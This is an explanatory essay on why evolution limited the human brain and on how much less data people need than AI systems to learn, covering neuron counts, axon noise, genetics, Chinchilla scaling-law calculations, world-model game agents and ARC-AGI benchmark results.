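Nobody has worked out a minimum like this for the brain's way of learning, or is close to doing so. Proofs that no better method exists are among the hardest in mathematics. Aaronson notes that computer scientists have been unable to prove even P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some puzzles whose answers are quick to check have no quick general solution. Measurement is therefore the main way to find out whether the brain is more like merge sort or the simple method. Two learners that can learn the same things may still differ enormously in speed and in how much experience they need, but this does not prove that a learner much better than the brain exists, or that anyone could build one.

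## What held back the evolution of the human brain

Nobody can calculate how far the human brain is from the best possible brain, but biologists can ask what kept it from improving further. The three main explanations lead to different predictions.

The *ceiling* explanation is that neurons can hardly do any better. If so, parts of the brain should be close to physical limits, and extra brain tissue should add almost nothing to an animal's abilities.

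One explanation is that better brains were possible, but a bigger brain needs more food and a longer childhood, and at some point these demands reduce an animal's number of offspring more than better thinking increases it. If so, people with larger brains should think slightly better, and a brain without those demands could improve.

The *lag* explanation is that evolution was still improving the brain when civilization began. If so, much of the population should still lack many helpful gene variants, and some of those variants should have spread recently.

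More than one explanation may be true, because a physical limit on one part of the brain can make other improvements harder. But the explanations have different consequences for machines. A computer doesn't have to grow up or wait for mutations, and a limit on neurons doesn't necessarily apply to silicon.

### Wiring, noise and heat

The best evidence for a ceiling comes from the brain's wiring. According to Scientific American, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which sit further apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry their signals. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases its speed by only about 40%. Doubling the speed would require an axon about four times as wide, which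 would use four times the energy and take up 16 times the space.

A growing brain therefore can't just add more and thicker wires. If the bundle joining the brain's two halves grew enough to keep them as fast and as well connected as in a smaller brain, it would push them apart and cancel the benefit. Large brains instead divide the work among specialized areas with few long connections between them. In 2009, a team led by Martijn van den Heuvel found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, so saving on wiring probably limits intelligence, as the cost explanation predicts.

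The alternative is to pack smaller neurons closer together, but very small neurons are unreliable. Neurons produce signals with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through, and heat can open a valve at random. In a thin axon, one valve opening this way can set off a false signal, while a thick axon has so many valves that one makes little difference. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres across. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* gives a lower limit of 80 to 100 nanometres, and *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that axons wider than 500 nanometres are reliable. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

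Other parts of the cell have a similar problem. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* found that the smallest compartments in its models fired about 30 times a second without any input. These compartments also had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power them.

Evolution probably can't make the thinnest axons much thinner, but that limits only one component of the brain. The way neurons are connected and the brain's ability to learn from experience could still have room to improve. A larger brain would also still be possible, though it would use more of the body's resources.

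Heat looks like less of a problem. Nearly all the energy the brain uses becomes heat, so doubling its 20 watts would add another 20 watts of heat, while a runner's body gets rid of several hundred. The blood would have to carry the extra heat out of the skull, which seems like a disadvantage but not a hard limit.

The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation. Scientific American suggests that this design may be close to the best that evolution could do with neurons. But these animals might also share it because evolution could not rebuild their brains from scratch.

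### Birth and childhood

The birth-canal hypothesis is that human brains stopped growing because a baby's head had to fit through a pelvis narrow enough for walking upright. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on when people can hope to improve on evolution, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) treat this as a real constraint that caesarean sections have partly removed.

Critics doubt that the pelvis was the constraint. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues argued in 2012 that a slightly wider pelvis would not have made walking much harder. In their view, babies are born when they are because their mothers cannot supply energy any faster.

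Either way, the limit applies to newborns, and the human brain grows mostly after birth. Evolution could have made that growth last longer, but Bostrom and Sandberg note that a longer period of immaturity was far riskier for our ancestors than it is now. This supports the view that the drawbacks of larger brains held evolution back more than the view that brains were near a limit on intelligence.

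### What other large brains show

Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, so brain size alone doesn't produce human intelligence. The total number of neurons can also be a misleading measure, because most neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, which carries out much of the brain's reasoning and planning, has far fewer.

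*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) counted the neurons in one African elephant's brain. The researchers dissolved the tissue into an even mixture of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples under a microscope. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza et al., 2025) used the same method on half of one whale's brain and doubled the result.

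| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | About 69 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 250.7 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion | 54.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them are in its cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. People have about three times as many neurons in the cortex as the elephant does. The human cortical count is uncertain, as Goriely found the whole-brain count to be. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies, but even the lowest is nearly twice the elephant's count.

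Neuron counts for whales are more controversial. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is almost twice the human number by the same method. They counted neurons in thin slices of tissue and scaled up, so each of the roughly 200 neurons counted per brain represented nearly 200 million. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think earlier counts were too high because the samples were so small. An earlier team had used slices to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in minke whales, four times Avelino-de-Souza's figure. Earlier work by one of Avelino-de-Souza's colleagues, using the dissolving method, predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale.

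Small samples alone probably don't explain the gap. A count of 200 has a chance error of about 7%, which is as likely to make it too low as too high, yet the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. The slices may have consistently missed sparse areas of cortex, but the new count covers only one whale, of a different species. If Mortensen and colleagues are right, an animal can have far more cortical neurons than we do without building anything. Otherwise, no known animal shows what a brain with more cortical neurons than ours could do.

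Comparisons with other primates suggest that human brains could have grown larger. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates most neurons stay nearly the same size. Scientific American reports that the owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of the marmoset's and about twice as many neurons. A rodent brain that doubled in mass would gain only 60% more neurons, and one with 100 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, the human cortex has as many neurons as a typical primate cortex of its mass. So there is no sign that each added gram of brain tissue had begun to yield fewer neurons, although more neurons don't necessarily mean better thinking.

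Neuron counts in elephants, whales and humans are weak evidence of a common ceiling. Some people argue for one on the grounds that all three stopped at roughly 100 to 200 billion neurons, but the totals in the table are similar only within a factor of four or five, and humans, who have the smallest of the three brains, have the most neurons in the cortex. It is also unclear whether growth had stopped. *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach us about growing old, says that brain size relative to the body rose tenfold in the elephant lineage, and that living elephants have the largest brains of any land mammal that ever lived.

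A better argument is that a whale could easily support a bigger brain. A minke whale's brain makes up about 0.04% of its body weight on average, so doubling it would add little to the food the whale needs. More neurons may therefore have brought whales little benefit. But an animal without hands can do less with a clever idea than a person can, so whales may have had little use for extra learning even if bigger brains can learn more.

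Neanderthals are a closer comparison because they made tools and had brains at least as large as ours. Their extinction is weak evidence that more brain tissue was no longer useful, because a species can die out for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and skulls don't preserve the number of neurons in the cortex or the connections between them.

### Small gains and shared knowledge

A modest improvement in the brain could have had large effects. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes a 2024 paper by the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi. They argue that people differ from other animals because they can handle more information of every kind, not because they have one special ability. They reviewed earlier research on simple tasks and found that people did better than other animals on virtually all of them. Children, for example,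 learn to recognize and remember images much faster than other primates. Cantlon and Piantadosi also showed mathematically that a small difference in memory can produce a large difference in ability.

Keeping one more item in mind can multiply what a brain can represent. Someone who knows 1,000 words and can keep two in mind can tell apart a million ordered pairs. If they can keep three in mind, the number of combinations rises to a billion. Most of these combinations are meaningless, so their number doesn't measure intelligence. If our lead over chimpanzees came from such small steps, one or two more might have been valuable, but we can't tell from the comparison, because it includes only animals with less capacity than ours.

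The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives culture much more of the credit. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post, draws on his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, in which he argues that people depend on copying what earlier generations discovered. Explorers starved in the Arctic, where Inuit families lived, because they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes, not because they had worse brains.

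*Limits to Learning* goes further and says that individual people are little or no more intelligent than chimpanzees, apart from an inborn urge to imitate. This is hard to reconcile with the tasks that Cantlon and Piantadosi reviewed. Researchers have also raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to talk as a child does. An urge to imitate may be part of the difference, but learning quickly from others is itself a mental ability.

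The post is more convincing about how much of their mental ability people leave unused. For most of history, few people could read, and the later spread of literacy shows that the obstacle was a lack of teaching, not genes. Brains much like ours existed long before anyone knew algebra. People's achievements at any one time therefore don't show the most their brains could do, so the ceiling explanation can't rely on them.

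### Differences between people

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a 2005 review that found a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability. At that correlation, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about five IQ points higher, and brain size would account for 11% of the variation in scores. Larger studies since then have mostly found correlations of 0.2 to 0.25. A good childhood diet could increase both brain size and test scores, so these figures may overstate the effect of size. Still, the evidence fits a small benefit from extra brain tissue better than no benefit.

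Genes also contribute to differences in intelligence. Twin studies of adults usually find that genetic differences account for more than half of the variation in IQ within a population, a share called *heritability*. This shows that evolution has not given everyone the same best set of genes, though it doesn't show how intelligent a person could be. Some genetic differences would remain even if human brains had reached the limit of intelligence, because harmful new mutations keep arising.

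The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that genes leave enormous room for higher intelligence. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and each person has only some of the helpful ones. If the effects simply add up, someone with all of them would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and that the helpful variant at each has a frequency of one half. Everyone inherits two copies of each place, or 20,000 copies in total. The average person has 10,000 helpful copies, with a standard deviation of

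√(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 71

The best possible set has 10,000 more helpful copies than average. One standard deviation is about 71 copies, so that set is about 141 standard deviations above average. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and the luckiest of them would have been only about 6.7 standard deviations above average, with about 10,475 of the 20,000 helpful copies, or just over half.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it fails at such extremes. Height also depends on thousands of genetic variants, and its genetic standard deviation is about six centimetres. The same calculation would make the tallest possible person more than ten metres tall, but bones and hearts that suit a two-metre body would fail long before a person reached that height.

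Researchers measure the effect of each variant in ordinary people, who have a mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones. The effect could shrink, disappear or reverse in someone who had all the other helpful ones. Bostrom and Sandberg give two examples of genes whose effects don't simply add up. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two cause a serious blood disease. The ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but seems to protect children against diarrhoea, so removing it would have both good and bad effects.

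Animal breeding suggests that there is still a lot of room. Modern meat chickens grow several times as heavy as their ancestors did at the same age, far outside the original range. They also often have leg and heart problems. Hsu's argument is therefore good evidence that people could be more intelligent than anyone so far, but the figure of 141 is almost no help in estimating how much more.

### Whether evolution was still at work

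The lag explanation requires helpful variants to spread slowly, as they do in Yudkowsky's formula. Bostrom and Sandberg likewise calculate that a variant that raises fitness by 0.1% would take 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of the population to half. They call the variant recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, but their figures fit a variant that helps anyone who carries it. A recessive variant with the same advantage and starting frequency would need about ten million generations, because hardly anyone would inherit two copies.

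So evolution could easily have left useful changes unfinished. Miles argues instead, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, that evolution stopped altogether once culture held large groups together, because natural selection had nothing left to act on. He concludes that no species anywhere can evolve to be more intelligent than us. But people in large societies still differ in how many children they have, and some of those differences depend on genes. Even if selection had stopped, that would explain why we are no more intelligent, but it wouldn't show that a more intelligent mind is impossible.

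Ancient DNA gives a more direct test. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of more than 8,000 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with that of people alive today. They found signs of selection on hundreds of variants, which is strong evidence against Miles's view. Variants associated today with higher test scores, higher income and more schooling had also become more common.

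This doesn't prove that people became more intelligent. Migrants brought new variants into Europe, and although the researchers tried to separate migration from selection, any error could add up across thousands of tiny effects. Modern studies of these variants can also confuse the effect of a child's genes with the effect of growing up with better-educated parents. And a variant linked to more schooling today may have spread for some other reason, such as better health, in people who never went to school. The preprint itself says it is unclear which traits helped people in the past.

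Selection may not favour intelligence now, either. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. The lag explanation is plausible for the period before farming, but it doesn't imply that evolution would have kept making people more intelligent.

### Which constraints a machine would share

Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that anyone who proposes to improve on a human ability should ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer: our circumstances have changed since we evolved, we want something evolution did not select for, or evolution had no way to produce the improvement. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) returns to the question. Bostrom and his colleagues were writing about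 people, but the question applies to machines too.

As Kaura pointed out, a machine doesn't have to eat, be born, or go through childhood. It needs electricity and cooling, but a supercomputer like Frontier can draw about a million times as much power as a brain.

Evolution also lacked the right materials. DNA can code only for proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times the energy that a cell gets from one molecule of its usual fuel. Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution was as unlikely to produce fast silicon chips as it was to produce diamond, however useful the chips might have been. The fact that evolution never produced such chips is therefore no reason to doubt that a machine can compute faster than a brain.

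Machines also face problems of wiring and noise, but their limits are different. Their parts have to exchange signals too, and according to Scientific American, a single misplaced atom could make a transistor of about ten nanometres behave unpredictably. But engineers can change the material or start again with a new design, while evolution has had to work with parts that are half a billion years old.

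Evolution also shaped the brain for purposes other than abstract thought. Our ancestors needed to notice predators while busy with something else, and Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that this is why people find it hard to concentrate on abstract problems. The designers of a machine that proves theorems can leave out this alertness to predators.

Some trade-offs come from the task itself, so a machine cannot avoid them. Suppose a bush yields ten berries in the first minute and half as many in each minute as in the one before, and the next bush is two minutes away. Someone who moves on after one minute collects 3.3 berries per minute, counting the walk. Staying for two minutes raises this to 3.75, but staying for six lowers it to about 2.5. More persistence helps people who give up too early and harms those who already stop at the right time. This may be why drugs that improve concentration tend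 to help people with low scores more than people with high ones. A machine could, however, calculate the best time to leave each bush.

Trade-offs between abilities are less certain to apply to machines. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man with an almost unlimited memory who had trouble recognizing faces because he noticed how much each one changed with its expression. A mind that remembers every detail may find it harder to see what matters. But a machine could keep both a full record and a separate summary, using some extra storage.

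Bostrom and Sandberg's question is hardest to answer for learning. Evolution could not make a chip, but it could change how neurons adjust to experience, and it had hundreds of millions of years to do so. Anyone who thinks a much better learning method exists should be able to explain why it didn't evolve. One possibility is that there were no useful intermediate stages, as with the wheel. Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution similarly could not shrink the appendix away gradually, because a smaller one is more likely to become infected. Another possibility is that a better method requires something neurons cannot do, such as copying what one brain has learned directly into another.

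*Limits to Learning* argues that a shortage of data limits machines as much as people, because even the best method can't work out the details of the world without observing them. Machines are most likely to share this constraint with us, but how much it holds them back depends on how much they can learn from each observation.

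## How much people and machines learn from the same data

People learn to talk, read and reason from far fewer words than companies use to train language models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million words by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models, the most capable ones available, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls "close to a million fold" more.

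A millionfold gap is at the upper end, because a model would need 200 trillion tokens to get a million times a person's 200 million. Alibaba used 36 trillion for its open model Qwen 3, which is 180,000 times a person's share. With 100 trillion tokens the gap is 500,000 times, and even with 10 trillion it is 50,000 times, which is still enormous.

Patel finds a smaller gap in driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even counting 16 years of everyday experience as well, Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. At 30 miles per hour, that is some 3,600 times the hours a sixteen-year-old has been awake, which fits his estimate. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads come to only about 70 times. Both figures are rough measures of training data, because Tesla doesn't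 train on every mile and Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The usual objection is that evolution gives people a head start, while a new language model begins with random settings.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. He puts it at three gigabytes, but it has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. A frontier model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers set in training, fill terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in our DNA.

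But a small prior can save a lot of data. The assumption that house prices are a weighted sum takes one line to write down, and in the earlier example it cut the number of sales needed from a trillion to a thousand. Patel similarly thinks that evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define what counts as an error, while the brain still forms its detailed connections within a lifetime. If so, much of people's efficiency comes from a compact set of design choices, which engineers might also find.

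He adds that a head start can't explain why each new skill takes so much data even after a model has finished its basic training. A programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. He says AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill. With one common method, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at every task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

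Patel bases this on job adverts from companies that supply the data, not on an experiment. The adverts are good evidence of what AI companies buy, but not of how little data a model needs. Models can also learn quickly from the text they are given. For example, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the instructions once.

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) lists several experiments in which networks learned about as well as people or animals from similar data. In one, from 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The best model scored 44.7 for translating into English, against 51.6 for a person who had studied the same materials. The next year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 performed about as well as the person. Both the models and the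 person had already learned other languages, so this comparison is much fairer than one that counts every word in a model's training data. Unlike the person, a model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless someone trains it again.

Another objection is that Patel counts only words, though children also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. By one estimate, the retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. With a small allowance for the second eye, a child would receive about 2.4 × 10^15 bits from sight by the age of 12. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits of information each, contain 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

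Patel's own estimate for the senses is far lower, equivalent to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The estimates differ so much because most of what we see is repetition. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives billions of bits but sees almost the same picture the whole time. Gwern considers the raw figure meaningless for this reason.

The intelligence of blind people is better evidence than either calculation. Sight probably supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet people born blind are generally as intelligent as anyone else. Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. The volume of sensory data therefore can't explain why people learn so efficiently, although a blind child still learns a great deal through touch and hearing.

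### What happens when familiar cues disappear

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people's earlier knowledge helps them play a video game. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that hid or changed what players would expect but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

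| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| The background looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the confusing background, but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
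| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues disappeared | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Twenty minutes may well be an underestimate, because the most frustrated players quit and nobody was allowed to play for more than 30 minutes.

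Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learned from rewards by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. It couldn't manage the full game, so they gave it a smaller one. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects and surfaces. The program took about 4 million actions with or without the disguise, so disguising the game reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

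If hiding every cue slowed people as much in the small game as in the full one, their advantage would fall to about 120-fold. That figure is a guess, and players with every cue hidden would still know that things fall and that arrow keys move a figure. The program also had a built-in bias. Its type of network is built to treat things that look the same as behaving the same, so it needed almost twice as many actions when matching objects stopped looking alike. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for a large part of people's advantage in this game, but the experiment can't show whether it accounts for all of it.

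### Practice in the imagination

Newer programs need much less experience because they learn a *world model*, a simulation of how their surroundings respond to actions, and use it to plan or practise. For example, before each move in an Atari video game, EfficientZero V2 (Shengjie Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates where a few possible actions might lead, focusing mostly on the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its latest model, so it can learn from the same experience more than once.

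The standard test gives a program 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 1 means the program matched a professional games tester who also had about two hours of practice. EfficientZero V2 had an average score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but it beat the tester in only 15 of the games. In Asterix, it scored about 62,000 points and the tester scored 8,500. In Private Eye, it scored 100 and the tester scored about 70,000.

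The program does best in fast games with frequent rewards. It often fails in games where it has to explore for a long time before earning a reward, and where a person benefits from already knowing, for example, that keys open doors. In many simple games, a machine can already learn more than a person from two hours of play, even without the person's lifetime of experience.

In 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap used a world model for Minecraft, a much more complicated game. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside its own simulation. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, without practice in the real game. Earlier programs had used 100 times as much data and done worse. Dreamer 4 could also learn most of what actions do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included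 the players' key presses and mouse movements. Still, 2,500 hours is more than five months of 16-hour days, and most new players find a diamond much sooner.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks a fair comparison of people and machines has to include imagined practice. The program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would still want to know about all 40 million even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest. At ten minutes each, 40 million games would take a person about 760 years. He adds that people who replay a game in their heads pay little attention to anything else, so their imagined practice mostly takes the place of new experience.

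Byrnes believes the brain learns much more efficiently than today's neural networks and researchers haven't discovered its method. He imagines a program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He thinks no existing general method would turn it into a competent driver, because companies would already be using one that could. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, though he bases that mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does.

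The companies might also have avoided such a method because a program that learned this way could be too large for a car. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses, and smaller networks usually need more data to reach the same skill. But a program in a driving simulator wouldn't have to fit in a car, and nobody has produced Byrnes's learner there either.

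### Getting more from the same text

Text has been plentiful, so AI companies have had little reason to train models to learn as much as possible from each page. Simply training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text.

In 2025 Yang and colleagues found a way for language models to learn more from a fixed collection of documents. They paired documents on similar subjects and trained a model to write one document in each pair from the other. The model then wrote new documents, which they added to the training data for models of three and six billion parameters. Those models' scores on a set of questions improved by up to about 60% as much as they would have with 20 times as much original text.

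Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on grids of cells before training it on any language. The grids in each sequence changed step by step according to a new hidden rule, which the model had to work out to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The grids contained no facts about the world, so the benefit must have come from learning how to look for patterns, a prior that a machine can acquire without any human data.

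Training models on easy text before hard text, as a school curriculum would, has helped less. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on up to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Models trained on easy text first have done little better than the others.

The successful methods improve data efficiency by 1.4 to 20 times. Some may help for the same reason, so their gains would not all multiply if combined. Even together, the methods would leave most of the gap between people and machines in learning from text.

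### Whether a bigger network would close the gap

Patel calculates that making networks larger would not be enough for today's methods to learn from as little data as people do. Larger networks do need less data to reach a given level of skill, so the brain's size may help explain why people need less. Patel uses 100 trillion synapses for the brain and about 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. If a synapse does the work of one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 20 times as large.

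He uses the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a language model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted this formula to their errors:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. The middle term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the last term is the extra error from having too little text.

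Computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the error is lowest when *α* times the size term equals *β* times the data term. With the published values, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, the size term is then 0.82 times the data term, so the two terms add up to 1.82 times the data term.

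An infinitely large network would have no size term. Its data term could therefore grow to 1.82 times its previous value before the total error returned to where it was. The data term is proportional to 1/*D*^0.28, so this happens when the amount of text falls by a factor of

(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

In other words, even unlimited parameters would cut the amount of text needed by only about 8.5 times. Patel rounds this to ten.

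Other researchers have fitted different values. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the original data from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the law to a different collection of text and assumed that *α* and *β* were equal. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) changed the formula because its data showed that model size and the amount of text do not affect the error independently. It raises the sum of the two terms to a power of about 0.3 to 0.45, but the best balance between the terms stays the same, so the calculation above still works.

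| Fit | *α* | *β* | Largest saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, earlier published runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

According to the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, an infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million words would do no better than a network with 54 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. That second network is smaller than any model Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

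This reasoning assumes that the original model had the best balance of size and text for its computation. Companies often train smaller models on much more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With the published values, if a model was trained on ten times the best amount of text for its size, an infinitely large network could match it with 29 times less text. For a model trained on 100 times the best amount, the saving is about 140 times. These savings are large, but they are still far smaller than the gap between people and machines, which is at least a factor of 50,000.

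The calculation also assumes that the formula holds for networks far larger than any tested so far. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula becomes less accurate as the gap in computation grows between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts. The formula also fits badly when a network has very little text for its size. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and could not explain why some of them had errors up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. A person has about 0.000002 words per synapse, far less text for their size than even those five models had. If the same pattern holds, a huge network trained in the usual way on very little text would do even worse than the formula predicts.

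The third assumption is that the training method stays the same. Gwern suggests that the brain is a huge network that learns in large, unstable steps from a small and varied set of experiences. Such a network might memorize poorly but find general rules that today's models miss. He rates the idea "unlikely" and proposes testing it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

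The error that the formula measures is also a poor guide to what people learn. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people do. Yet people understand much more of what they read. The scaling law therefore shows that larger networks alone won't learn to predict text from as few words as a person encounters, but it doesn't show how much data a machine needs for the things people do better.

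### The ARC tests

Chollet's ARC test now has three versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles in the first, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI reports a score of 98.5% for its model GPT-6 Astra, so people no longer lead on that version.

ARC-AGI-2 is harder for machines. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, but two to ten people tried each one, so an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77% by February 2026.

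The best models have read trillions of tokens before they see a puzzle. CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and colleagues, has no earlier training and learns from one puzzle at a time by looking for a short description of it. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, reports that CompressARC solves about 20 to 34% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. So a few examples and well-chosen assumptions are enough to solve a fair share of the easier puzzles, but hardly any of the harder ones.

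ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. About 500 members of the public tried the games first. To score well, an AI system has to finish each level and use few actions compared with the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. The best AI score in March was about 0.5%.

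GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The lower score came from the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Both scores were the best published by then.

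In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, critics said that the record scores depend on heavy optimization of the set-up. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The other harness may be fairer for comparing models with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves. Much of the difference between scores on the two harnesses seems to come from memory, not learning. With its reasoning effort set to low, Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98% on the other. In July OpenAI had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by switching on the same two features (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

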